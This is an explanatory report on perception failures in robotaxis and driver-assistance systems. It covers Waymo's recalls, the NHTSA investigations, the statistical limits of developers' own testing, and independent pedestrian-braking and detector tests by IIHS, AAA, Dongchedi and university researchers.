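Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo's chronology doesn't mention NHTSA's question from the week before, though the question very likely played a part. The company maintained that its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service around school hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

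### The part played by remote staff

CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported a twentieth violation in Austin in early December, and by mid-January the school district had counted 24.

One failure occurred on 12 January 2026, when a remote agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that a bus in Austin had no active signals. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out in clear daylight. The NTSB's preliminary report shows that the car behaved better than the outcome suggests. It was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus and was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers passed the bus before the car moved, and a fifth followed it past.

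The December recall probably could not have prevented this. It changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against staying put, but here the car stayed put until a person gave it wrong information. The public documents do not show how confident the perception system was about the signals or how much weight the car gave the person's answer. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause and is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January with a bus on a special-needs route.

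NHTSA had asked about remote staff before this incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo when the car or a remote agent may decide to pass a stopped bus. It also asked how Waymo's system detects and classifies such buses, how many times each vehicle had encountered one, and how the company had first learned of each incident. A complete public answer to the last question would show how many of these failures Waymo found itself.

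### Did the school-bus fix work?

In December the district also provided seven buses for a four-hour session so that Waymo could record their lights and signals. School Transportation News reported "another two or three violations" after the session. Pickford, an official with the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket but that "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket affects how a robotaxi drives only if engineers change the software, but a successful change corrects every car at once. Repeated violations after an update therefore suggest either that the update missed part of the problem or that there is a second problem.

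The Austin district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, then five more in the eight weeks to mid-January. The lower rate may not reflect an improvement, because those eight weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter break, when buses run less or not at all.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to determine whether the recall had cured the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the October 2025 investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query could lead NHTSA to seek a new or wider recall, but the agency has not found that the fix failed.

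"Most" is hard to interpret without the numbers, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA marked the total as confidential. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If NHTSA counted incidents for most of the following year, a majority could fall after the fix even though the weekly rate had dropped sharply. If the later incidents were bunched into the first few months, the rate may hardly have changed. Distinguishing these cases would require the date of each incident and the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period.

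Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if correct, but a car receives a citation only where a camera or an officer catches it, and schools were closed for part of that time. Earlier in the year, Waymo told The Independent that it was invested in performance around school buses "that exceeds human-driven vehicles". In support, it said its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure doesn't count the known school-bus violations, because none of them involved a collision.

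### Closed freeways and flooded roads

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix began driving into freeway sections closed for planned roadworks. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo listed one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Its Field Safety Committee started reviewing them on 20 April, nine days after the first event and one day after the last five. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put measures in place to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

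On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and entered lanes where work was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The April measures had either not worked or been too narrow. The Phoenix cars had missed signs at closed ramps, while the Bay Area cars were already on the freeway when they reached the cones. Waymo described these 13 events individually, but the committee also considered "other events", so the real total is probably higher.

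The public documents don't show how Waymo learned of any of these failures. Passengers noticed at least one. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to an interview with a Bay Area couple who said their car sped through a work zone with police behind it. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) describes a rider who expected to die and whom Waymo offered three free rides. A passenger's complaint, a call from the police and an alert in the car's own data could all have reached the company within minutes of each other.

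Waymo said its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. It did not specify whether perception or planning was at fault in the Bay Area.

Waymo first reported the recall of 3,871 vehicles on 12 June. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement that the remedy was still in development. Waymo began installing new software four days later, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It told Reuters that it had "identified an area of improvement" and had restricted freeway driving voluntarily.

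A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could drive into floodwater. The recall came after an empty car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April and the company reviewed similar situations. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car slow down and then continue into standing water on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the car had detected something, but doesn't show whether it had recognised deep water. As a temporary measure, Waymo limited driving in bad weather and updated its maps. It later suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, so it evidently did not consider the problem solved.

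### Avride and Tesla

Avride, a smaller company that supplies robotaxis to Uber, had a safety monitor in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes that led NHTSA to investigate it in May 2026. According to a summary in The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, NHTSA said Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for stopped or slow-moving vehicles, and struck stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash, in Dallas in December 2025, caused a minor injury.

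The monitors sitting in the cars presumably noticed every crash first, but it is unclear whether Avride recognised the 16 crashes as a pattern before NHTSA did. The company said that incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage. That may be true, but the rate could still have been high.

In August, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles because it could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. That description matches the first group of crashes well but does not obviously cover the cars that hit stationary objects. It also does not identify the cause, since a car that moves into an occupied lane may have failed to detect the other vehicle, or may have detected it and expected it to give way. NHTSA's phrase "inappropriate assertiveness" fits the second explanation better, but the agency also cited "insufficient competence", which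 could cover either.

The Tesla investigation concerns driver assistance, not an ADS. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes in which cars using Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023. The agency learned of the crashes from reports that its standing order requires.

Of these cases, Tesla's is the most directly related to perception, because the system relies on cameras and each of those conditions can blind a camera. NHTSA opened the inquiry to examine whether the system can detect when its view is poor and respond suitably. At that point, it had not shown that a failure to do so caused the four crashes, and an inattentive driver could have contributed to any of them. Tesla says the driver must supervise the system at all times. In March 2026, NHTSA appears to have upgraded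 the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that normally comes before the agency asks for a recall.

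## Why do developers' own tests miss rare failures?

Developers' own extensive tests missed every fault behind the recalls of 2024 to 2026. In several papers, Waymo's employees describe driving a test fleet on public roads with trained drivers at the wheel and running each new version of the software in simulation. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the simulated scenes come from recordings made on public roads or closed courses, or engineers build them from scratch. Waymo also replays many old drives to the new software to find situations that the previous version handled better.

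*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of Waymo's test programmes, which covers emergencies that somebody else causes, such as a driver running a red light. Staff act out a conflict on a closed track, using dummies where people would be at risk, while a vehicle records the scene with its sensors. Engineers replay the sensor data to each new version of the software, so the test includes perception as well as planning. They can also change another vehicle's position or speed to make the conflict tighter. To pass, the software must have no more collisions or serious injuries than a computer model of a sober, attentive driver in each of 35 groups of scenarios, so good results in one group can't offset bad ones in another. Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios for the start of driverless service in San Francisco and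 central Phoenix, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a software release, including collision avoidance, predicted crash rates, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians. Waymo's Safety Board then decides whether to release the software, how quickly to spread it through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles among cities. Staff closely monitor the first cars to get the new version to see whether they perform as predicted.

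### What the tests catch

Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked an entire deployment. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver took over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided in a conflict someone else started. Waymo's collection of scenarios had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those 106, a vehicle pulled out of a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way.

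Waymo added the missing scenarios, so road testing improved the collection. But vehicles pulling out of driveways are common, and Waymo had been developing this programme for about six years. If a quarter of the dangerous situations in ordinary test driving were still missing, the share is probably larger among situations too rare to turn up in test driving.

The programme is also deliberately limited. It covers only conflicts that another road user starts, and leaves chains, floodwater and closed freeways to other tests. It also does not repeat each scenario with every possible pedestrian or vehicle. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing all appearances could require hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios. Waymo instead tests separately how well its perception system detects each type of road user, and assumes from those results that the car will respond equally well to different-looking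 examples of the same type. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of tests, but the assumption fails when the network misses a pedestrian because of an unusual coat.

### The rule of three

If a car has a small probability *p* of failing in any given mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. A clean run is good evidence against any value of *p* that would make such a run unlikely. Taking 5% as the limit gives e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A million clean miles can rule out a rate above three failures per million miles, but not a rate of one per million.

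*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

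Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that safety might be impossible to measure accurately until a great many of the cars were on the road.

Waymo is now driving many of the miles that Kalra and Paddock wanted as proof of safety before release. It had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put its pace at 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, 275 million miles take less than a year and a half, though 8.8 billion would still take 44 years. But Waymo is collecting these miles after release, with passengers on board and pedestrians around the car.

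### A failure once in ten million miles

Few perception failures kill anyone, so counting deaths misses most of them. A hypothetical car that encounters a rope across a driveway once every 10,000 miles, and misreads it once every 1,000 encounters, would fail this way once every 10 million miles.

| | Test fleet | Deployed fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 1 million miles a year | 4 million miles a week |
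| Encounters with the situation | 100 a year | 400 a week |
| Average wait for one failure | 10 years | 2.5 weeks |
| Clean driving needed to show a rate below one in 10 million miles | 30 years | 7.5 weeks |

The test fleet has about a 90% chance of not seeing the failure in any given year. Its engineers would then watch the car handle the rope correctly about 100 times and might well conclude that it reads ropes reliably. But by the rule of three, which works for encounters as well as miles, 100 clean encounters only show that the car misreads fewer than about 3% of ropes, and that limit is 30 times the true rate. The deployed fleet, however, would fail about 21 times a year in front of passengers and passers-by.

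Testing on a closed course is faster. Staff could stage 3,000 encounters with a rope in a few weeks, and if the car misread none of them, that would show that it misreads fewer than about one in 1,000. But staff must first think of testing a rope, and they must also vary the encounters in whatever way causes the failure. If the car misses only thin grey ropes at dusk, 3,000 encounters with a thick white one at noon prove very little.

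### Why average accuracy misleads

A developer can also measure perception directly, by counting how often the network detects the pedestrians in a set of recordings. Even if the network detects them in 99% of frames, the danger depends on how the other 1% is distributed.

Suppose a car passes 10,000 pedestrians, each in view for five seconds at ten frames a second. The network has 500,000 chances to detect a pedestrian and misses 5,000, or 1%. If the misses are independent, they are nearly harmless, because the network almost always detects the pedestrian in the next frame, a tenth of a second later. The chance that it misses the same person in five given frames in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But the 5,000 misses could also be 100 people whom the network misses in all 50 frames. Its average accuracy would still be 99%, but it would miss one pedestrian in every hundred for the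 entire time they were in view.

Real networks fall in between, and many of their misses have a lasting cause. Philip Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) shows a network that missed a person standing next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. Both causes would last longer than a tenth of a second. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. A road worker in a yellow jacket would be just as unlike that training data in the fiftieth frame as in the first.

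*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models how long a miss lasts as well as how often one occurs. In its example, when a car travelling faster than 15 m/s between intersections overlooks a hazard, an average of 0.8 seconds passes before it either detects the hazard or crashes. In 0.8 seconds, the car travels at least 12 metres.

A test set also contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests when its frames are correlated. Fifty frames of one pedestrian are closer to one test than to fifty, so the 500,000 detections above amount to at most 10,000 independent tests. The number is lower if most of those pedestrians were similar, such as adults in dark coats on a dry afternoon.

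Adding a second detector helps only if it fails at different times from the first. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* tested five camera networks on recognising a stop sign, mostly in simulation. Fog and low sun reduced performance the most overall, and it dropped further when something also hid part of the sign. All five networks were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, and the study did not test lidar or radar, so a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor may do much better. For cameras, though, the result suggests that a second network adds the least protection in difficult conditions such as fog and low sun, when the car needs it most.

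### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rarity makes failures hard to fix as well as hard to find. Developers train a neural network by showing it batches of examples and adjusting its internal numbers slightly after each batch. The direction of each adjustment is an average over the batch. Liu and Feng argue that the safety effects of ordinary driving cancel out in this average, so it adds only noise, and that the useful information comes from the few critical examples, such as crashes and near misses.

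Let ρ be the share of critical examples in the data. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the ordinary examples counted as zero. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, and the developer needs about a million times as much data to find the right direction with the same precision. Most research on unbalanced training data deals with ratios of around 100 to one.

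The proof assumes that ordinary examples are as noisy as critical ones, which Liu and Feng point out is plausible early in training. Later, a network that already handles ordinary driving well should need only small corrections from ordinary examples, so the real penalty is probably well below a million.

One answer, which Liu and Feng themselves suggest, is to train only on critical events. But it's hard to decide which events to include. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network must also learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. And the start of a crash recording may show only ordinary driving. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, train a network in stages, each with a higher proportion of rare events in the data, to predict how likely a critical event is from one moment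 to the next. This may reduce the noise, but it doesn't help with kinds of events that nobody has recorded or imagined.

Liu and Feng also wrote that no Level 4 cars were commercially available and that self-driving cars were still much less safe than human drivers. The first claim was doubtful even in 2022, since Waymo had been carrying the public in driverless cars in the Phoenix suburbs since 2020. The curse of rarity evidently does not prevent deployment, but it helps explain why deployed cars still have rare faults.

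### The heavy tail

Whether enough driving would eventually remove those faults depends on how many different kinds there are. Koopman compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Each car drives a billion test miles, and its developer fixes every fault that appears.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
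| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises afterwards | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

The two cars start with the same record. After a billion miles, one is almost free of surprises, while the other has hardly improved, even though its developer has fixed about 1,000 faults. The right-hand column shows what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each kind of rare event adds little risk, but there are so many kinds that together they make up most of it. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that if the real world is like this, a developer who simply drives, waits for failures and fixes them may never reach acceptable safety.

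The arithmetic assumes that each fix cures only one kind of surprise, which is probably too pessimistic. A network trained on more chains may also get better at ropes and cables, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* accepts that generalising from known cases to whole classes will help. Developers also search for rare cases. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents two tools for finding rare failures and turning them into training data, and the driverless-truck developer Kodiak has a tool that searches for situations likely to end in a collision. The risk-management company DNV argues for such searches in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, warning that nearly all the cases covered by random testing may be "uninformative safe cases". Accelerated simulation is one way to reduce that waste.

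None of these companies shows how many rare failures its tools still miss. Mobileye also argues in *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* that learning from data becomes less efficient when the difficult cases are heavy-tailed. Koopman notes that training a network on a known failure sometimes doesn't fix it. His example, the Austin school buses, is debatable because Waymo did not blame that defect on a lack of training data.

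A car can handle some things it doesn't recognise by slowing down or asking a remote assistant, but only if it can tell that the scene is strange. Koopman considers remote staff essential for robotaxis today, but machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car can make a mistake without asking for help. For example, if the network doesn't detect a pedestrian, nothing prompts the rest of the system to call for help.

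Even if developers' tests miss rare failures, their cars may still crash less often than human drivers. American drivers had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles in 2013, according to Kalra and Paddock. A car that encountered one dangerous surprise per million miles and crashed every time would have fewer crashes than that, although this comparison doesn't account for how severe they would be.

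The recalls since 2024 are weak evidence for a heavy tail, because school buses, roadworks and floods are common. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road, so he counts every mistake made by a car without an equipment defect as an edge case. That makes the claim true by definition, and it therefore isn't evidence of how many kinds of failure remain. The recalls suggest that much of the problem is familiar situations that developers tested too little. These should be easier to deal with than 100,000 surprises, because developers can write tests for situations they already know about.

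### The people who write the tests

According to Koopman's slides, closed-course testing and simulation each "only tests things you have thought of". The developer's staff design both the system and its tests, so an engineer who did not think of a rope when choosing the training data will probably not think of one when writing the tests.

Waymo reduces this risk by drawing scenarios from police crash records, naturalistic studies of human drivers and its own road data. But crash records mostly show human mistakes. The collision avoidance programme also compares the software with a model of an attentive human. Kusano and colleagues saw little value in adding more scenarios that the model passes easily, because they reasoned that the software would have the same outcome. This is often wrong for perception failures. An attentive human can easily avoid a chain across a car park entrance in daylight,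 but Waymo's cars hit several such barriers. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that the software might fail where a human would not, and they leave such failures to Waymo's other methods.

Repeating the same tests makes the problem worse. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox", named after the way a pesticide leaves behind the insects that resist it. If engineers fix bugs until the software passes every test, they have removed only the bugs that those tests can find. A slightly different scene may be enough to trigger some of the others.

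The company that runs the tests also judges the results. At Waymo, the specialists in charge of each method recommend the targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them and the Safety Board approves them. Favarò and colleagues recognise the danger of confirmation bias. Waymo therefore has a separate team write its safety case and another reviewer check it for bias, but all of them work inside the company. Their paper gives no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the process is.

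Developers have a lot of room for judgement when they assess their own test results. Before Waymo's San Francisco and Phoenix launch, for example, the software's score fell in a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car. Kusano and colleagues found that the new version braked early and hard where the old one had passed close to the pedestrian. This produced more simulated collisions, but they considered it more cautious driving. The score still met Waymo's criteria, so they did no further testing. Their explanation is plausible, and they deserve credit for publishing it, but the developer itself decided that a worse score on pedestrians was acceptable.

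Commercial pressure pushes such judgements towards release. A delay costs money immediately and with certainty, whereas a failure that happens once in 10 million miles may never hurt anyone. Cruise's collapse showed that developers have a powerful reason to avoid disasters, but that reason is weaker for a fault that usually leads to nothing worse than an embarrassing video. Koopman complains that companies use "edge case" as a public-relations excuse for such faults.

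### What an update does to old evidence

The rule of three assumes that the car stays the same for all *n* miles, but developers keep changing the software in robotaxis. Strictly speaking, the mile count restarts at zero with every new version.

If a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. If nothing goes wrong, those miles alone show only that the failure rate is below about one per 8 million miles, whereas 200 million failure-free miles with unchanged software would show a rate below about one per 67 million. A gradual rollout is even less likely to reveal a rare fault. If 5% of the fleet runs the new version for a week, it covers 200,000 miles and has about a 2% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 10 million miles. A gradual rollout is still worthwhile because it should catch a fault that occurs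 every few thousand miles.

Evidence from earlier software versions can still be useful after an update. A correction to the map of one city, for example, probably has no effect on how the car detects pedestrians in another. Waymo combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions that it considers still relevant, and Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in the prediction depends on the type of data. But it is hard to know which earlier data is still relevant. Waymo traced the school-bus defect to an update, so the earlier versions' record of waiting correctly for buses was no longer good evidence that the new version would wait. Replaying those encounters to the new software could have exposed the change if Waymo had kept enough of them and checked whether the car kept waiting.

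## What can outside testers learn without the developer's help?

Outside testers can try situations that the developer's engineers never thought of, and they are not under pressure to meet a release date. Their main difficulty is getting access to the car, so in practice they test cars that anyone can buy or perception software that researchers have published. All the track and road tests below involved driver assistance, not an ADS.

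The American tests cover automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. AEB is more limited than Level 2 driver assistance because it acts only briefly, in an emergency.

### Reflective clothing at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tested whether AEB recognises pedestrians in road workers' high-visibility clothing. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes the tests, which used three 2023 models. Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy that was crossing the track at right angles. The crosswalk was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux (federal guidance recommends 20).

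The table shows the average percentage by which each car, using low-beam headlights, slowed before reaching the dummy. The three figures in each cell are for no lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 9, 39 | 30, 31, 84 | 100, 100, 100 |
| White | 0, 95, 62 | 38, 33, 32 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Reflective jacket | 0, 0, 0 | 53, 58, 62 | 100, 100, 100 |
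| Reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 82, 100 |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the strips, although the movement of such strips helps human drivers recognise a walking person quickly. IIHS doesn't know why the two cars failed to slow. The training data may have lacked similar people, a possibility suggested by Koopman's early perception system, which had trouble with bright yellow clothing. Another possibility is that the strips dazzled the cameras.

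Some other results are odd. For example, the Honda slowed more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. IIHS doesn't give the number of runs behind each average, so the difference could be caused by the software or by chance.

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, ran a similar test with four newer cars and published every run. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), an adult dummy walked across the path of a car travelling at 25 mph. At night, the cars used low beams and there was no street lighting. The high-visibility outfit was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of the class that many American road workers wear. Each car made five runs in each condition, and the table shows how many times it avoided the dummy:

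| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In AAA's night test, 2019 versions of the same models hit the dummy in all 16 runs, while the newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, the newer cars avoided it in 13 runs, but the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five.

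The Accord responded in three of its five night runs with ordinary clothing and in none with reflective clothing. If clothing had no effect, all three responses would still fall in the ordinary-clothing group about one time in 12, so five runs are too few to be sure that clothing caused the difference. But the CR-V, another Honda, also did not respond to reflective clothing in IIHS's separate test, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

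In AAA's daytime tests with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned the driver every time but never applied its automatic brakes. The test drivers lifted off the accelerator after a warning, which made the electric motor slow the car slightly. AAA's table shows that the car still hit the dummy twice, at about 16 mph, although AAA says the slowing was enough to avoid an impact.

### Ratings for night-time braking

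In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began rating pedestrian automatic emergency braking in the dark. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported that four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half earned a basic score or no credit. According to FenderBender's article of the same title, an adult dummy either crossed the road or walked along its edge in less than 1 lux, about the light of a full moon. Cars approached at 12 to 37 mph, and testers ran each test five times.

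IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes the current programme, which tests cars by day and night and runs each scenario three times at each speed. Cars earn points for how much they slow down on average, so they can do fairly well without always stopping in time. Since March, when IIHS (2026) tightened its criteria, a car has needed the top pedestrian rating, "good", to win the institute's highest award. By that month, 45 models had met all the criteria.

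Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, also tests pedestrian braking in the dark. Under its 2024 rules, a car earned no points for this braking if it scored below 18 in tests of how badly its front end would injure a pedestrian. The programme grades Level 2 driver assistance separately. In *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, Euro NCAP assesses nine cars it tested in 2025 on how well each system keeps the driver involved and whether it can avoid a crash. Euro NCAP criticised Tesla for misleading buyers with the name "Autopilot".

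### The federal standard and its delay

These ratings are voluntary, but in the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 will require most new vehicles to have AEB. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that the systems must work at up to 90 mph and avoid vehicles ahead and pedestrians in a series of tests at increasing speeds. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark. The standard is stricter than IIHS's scoring in that a car fails if it hits the dummy, even after slowing from 25 mph to 5 mph.

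On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The old dates stand until the agency issues a final rule, despite the headline on its announcement. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal's formal publication.

NHTSA's main reason for the delay is that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds or in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on false alarms. Both concerns are reasonable, but the delay also carries risks for pedestrians. AAA cites estimates that 7,318 pedestrians died on American roads in 2023, about 77% of them at night. IIHS has found that pedestrian automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads.

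The Camry and Forester show that an ordinary car can already stop for a dummy in the dark at 25 mph, but not that it can do so at the higher speeds in the standard. NHTSA has separately announced that the 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first car to pass its new driver-assistance tests for consumer ratings, which include pedestrian braking.

### Dongchedi's tests in China

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi, owned by TikTok's owner ByteDance, worked with the state broadcaster CCTV to run much larger tests of Level 2 driver assistance. According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), Dongchedi closed a real highway for several days and put 36 cars through dangerous situations. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, passing five of the six highway scenarios.

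The "216 crashes" in Electrek's headline can't be right if two of the cars passed five scenarios each. The figure is almost certainly the number of test runs, since 36 cars driving each of six scenarios once would make 216 runs.

A second test, described in Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*, took place in city streets with pedestrians and two-wheelers. Davidson (2025), in *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations*, reports that 26 cars went through nine scenarios, again with one run each, and that some cars hit child dummies.

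Each car ran each scenario only once, so a car that would fail half the time had an even chance of passing. The ranking of individual cars is therefore weak evidence, especially where two cars differ by a single scenario. The tests provide much better evidence about driver assistance in general, because 36 different cars faced each highway hazard.

Bridging News reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed the "top results" in China even though Tesla could not train on local data. Grace Tao, who runs Tesla's business in the region, said that rankings were not the focus. Some critics turned the results into a political argument. Dongchedi replied that the results applied only to the specific scenarios and did not measure the systems' overall ability. It is unclear whether Chinese regulators acted on the tests.

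iChongqing reports that Dongchedi presented the tests as public education about the limits of driver assistance, and that the videos had more than nine million views on one platform by 30 July. Some viewers concluded that drivers must stay in control, which is the right lesson for a Level 2 system.

### Testing published detectors

University researchers usually can't afford a closed highway, but they can run published pedestrian detectors on photographs. These detectors are examples of one component, not a full driver assistance system or ADS, and a company's own version may be much better.

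In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. They labelled the pedestrians by age and gender and used existing labels for skin tone. On average, the detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults. They missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones.

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* publicised both findings, although the study had not tested any driverless cars. When Li and colleagues revised the study and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the skin-tone gap shrank to 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant.

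In the original tables, almost the whole gap came from two of the eight detectors, which missed exactly the same share of dark-skinned pedestrians, 38.78%, despite being very different networks. Other researchers could see this warning sign because the paper gave figures for each detector. In the revised tables, both detectors miss far fewer of these pedestrians. The most likely explanation is an error in how the first version processed their results.

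The age gap grew slightly in the revision, to 20.14 points. It also remained when Li and colleagues reduced the number of adults to make the groups closer in size. One likely reason is that children take up fewer pixels, and the detectors miss small figures more often. This limits what the result means for safety, because a detector that misses a child far away may still detect the same child in time to brake, and photographs can't show whether it would.

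In the revised study, the detectors performed worse at night than by day, and the gaps between groups were larger. In rain, they missed 50.6% of children, compared with 39.2% in dry weather. But every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rain figure is based on only about 20 children.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including some of the same ones, on a much larger sample of about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They looked at posture instead of age or skin tone. At one common confidence setting, the detectors missed pedestrians seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than those facing the camera, and 6.3 percentage points more often than those facing away. A person seen from the side is often crossing the road, so this weakness affects the people most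 likely to enter the car's path.

Hiding a joint in the lower body, such as a knee, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for hiding part of the head. A parked car often hides the lower body of a pedestrian behind it. At the same setting, the best detector missed 5.6% of pedestrians and the worst missed 41.9%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that better detectors generally had smaller gaps between groups. Testers can therefore learn little about the detector in a particular car from an average over published detectors.

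### What 20 clean runs prove

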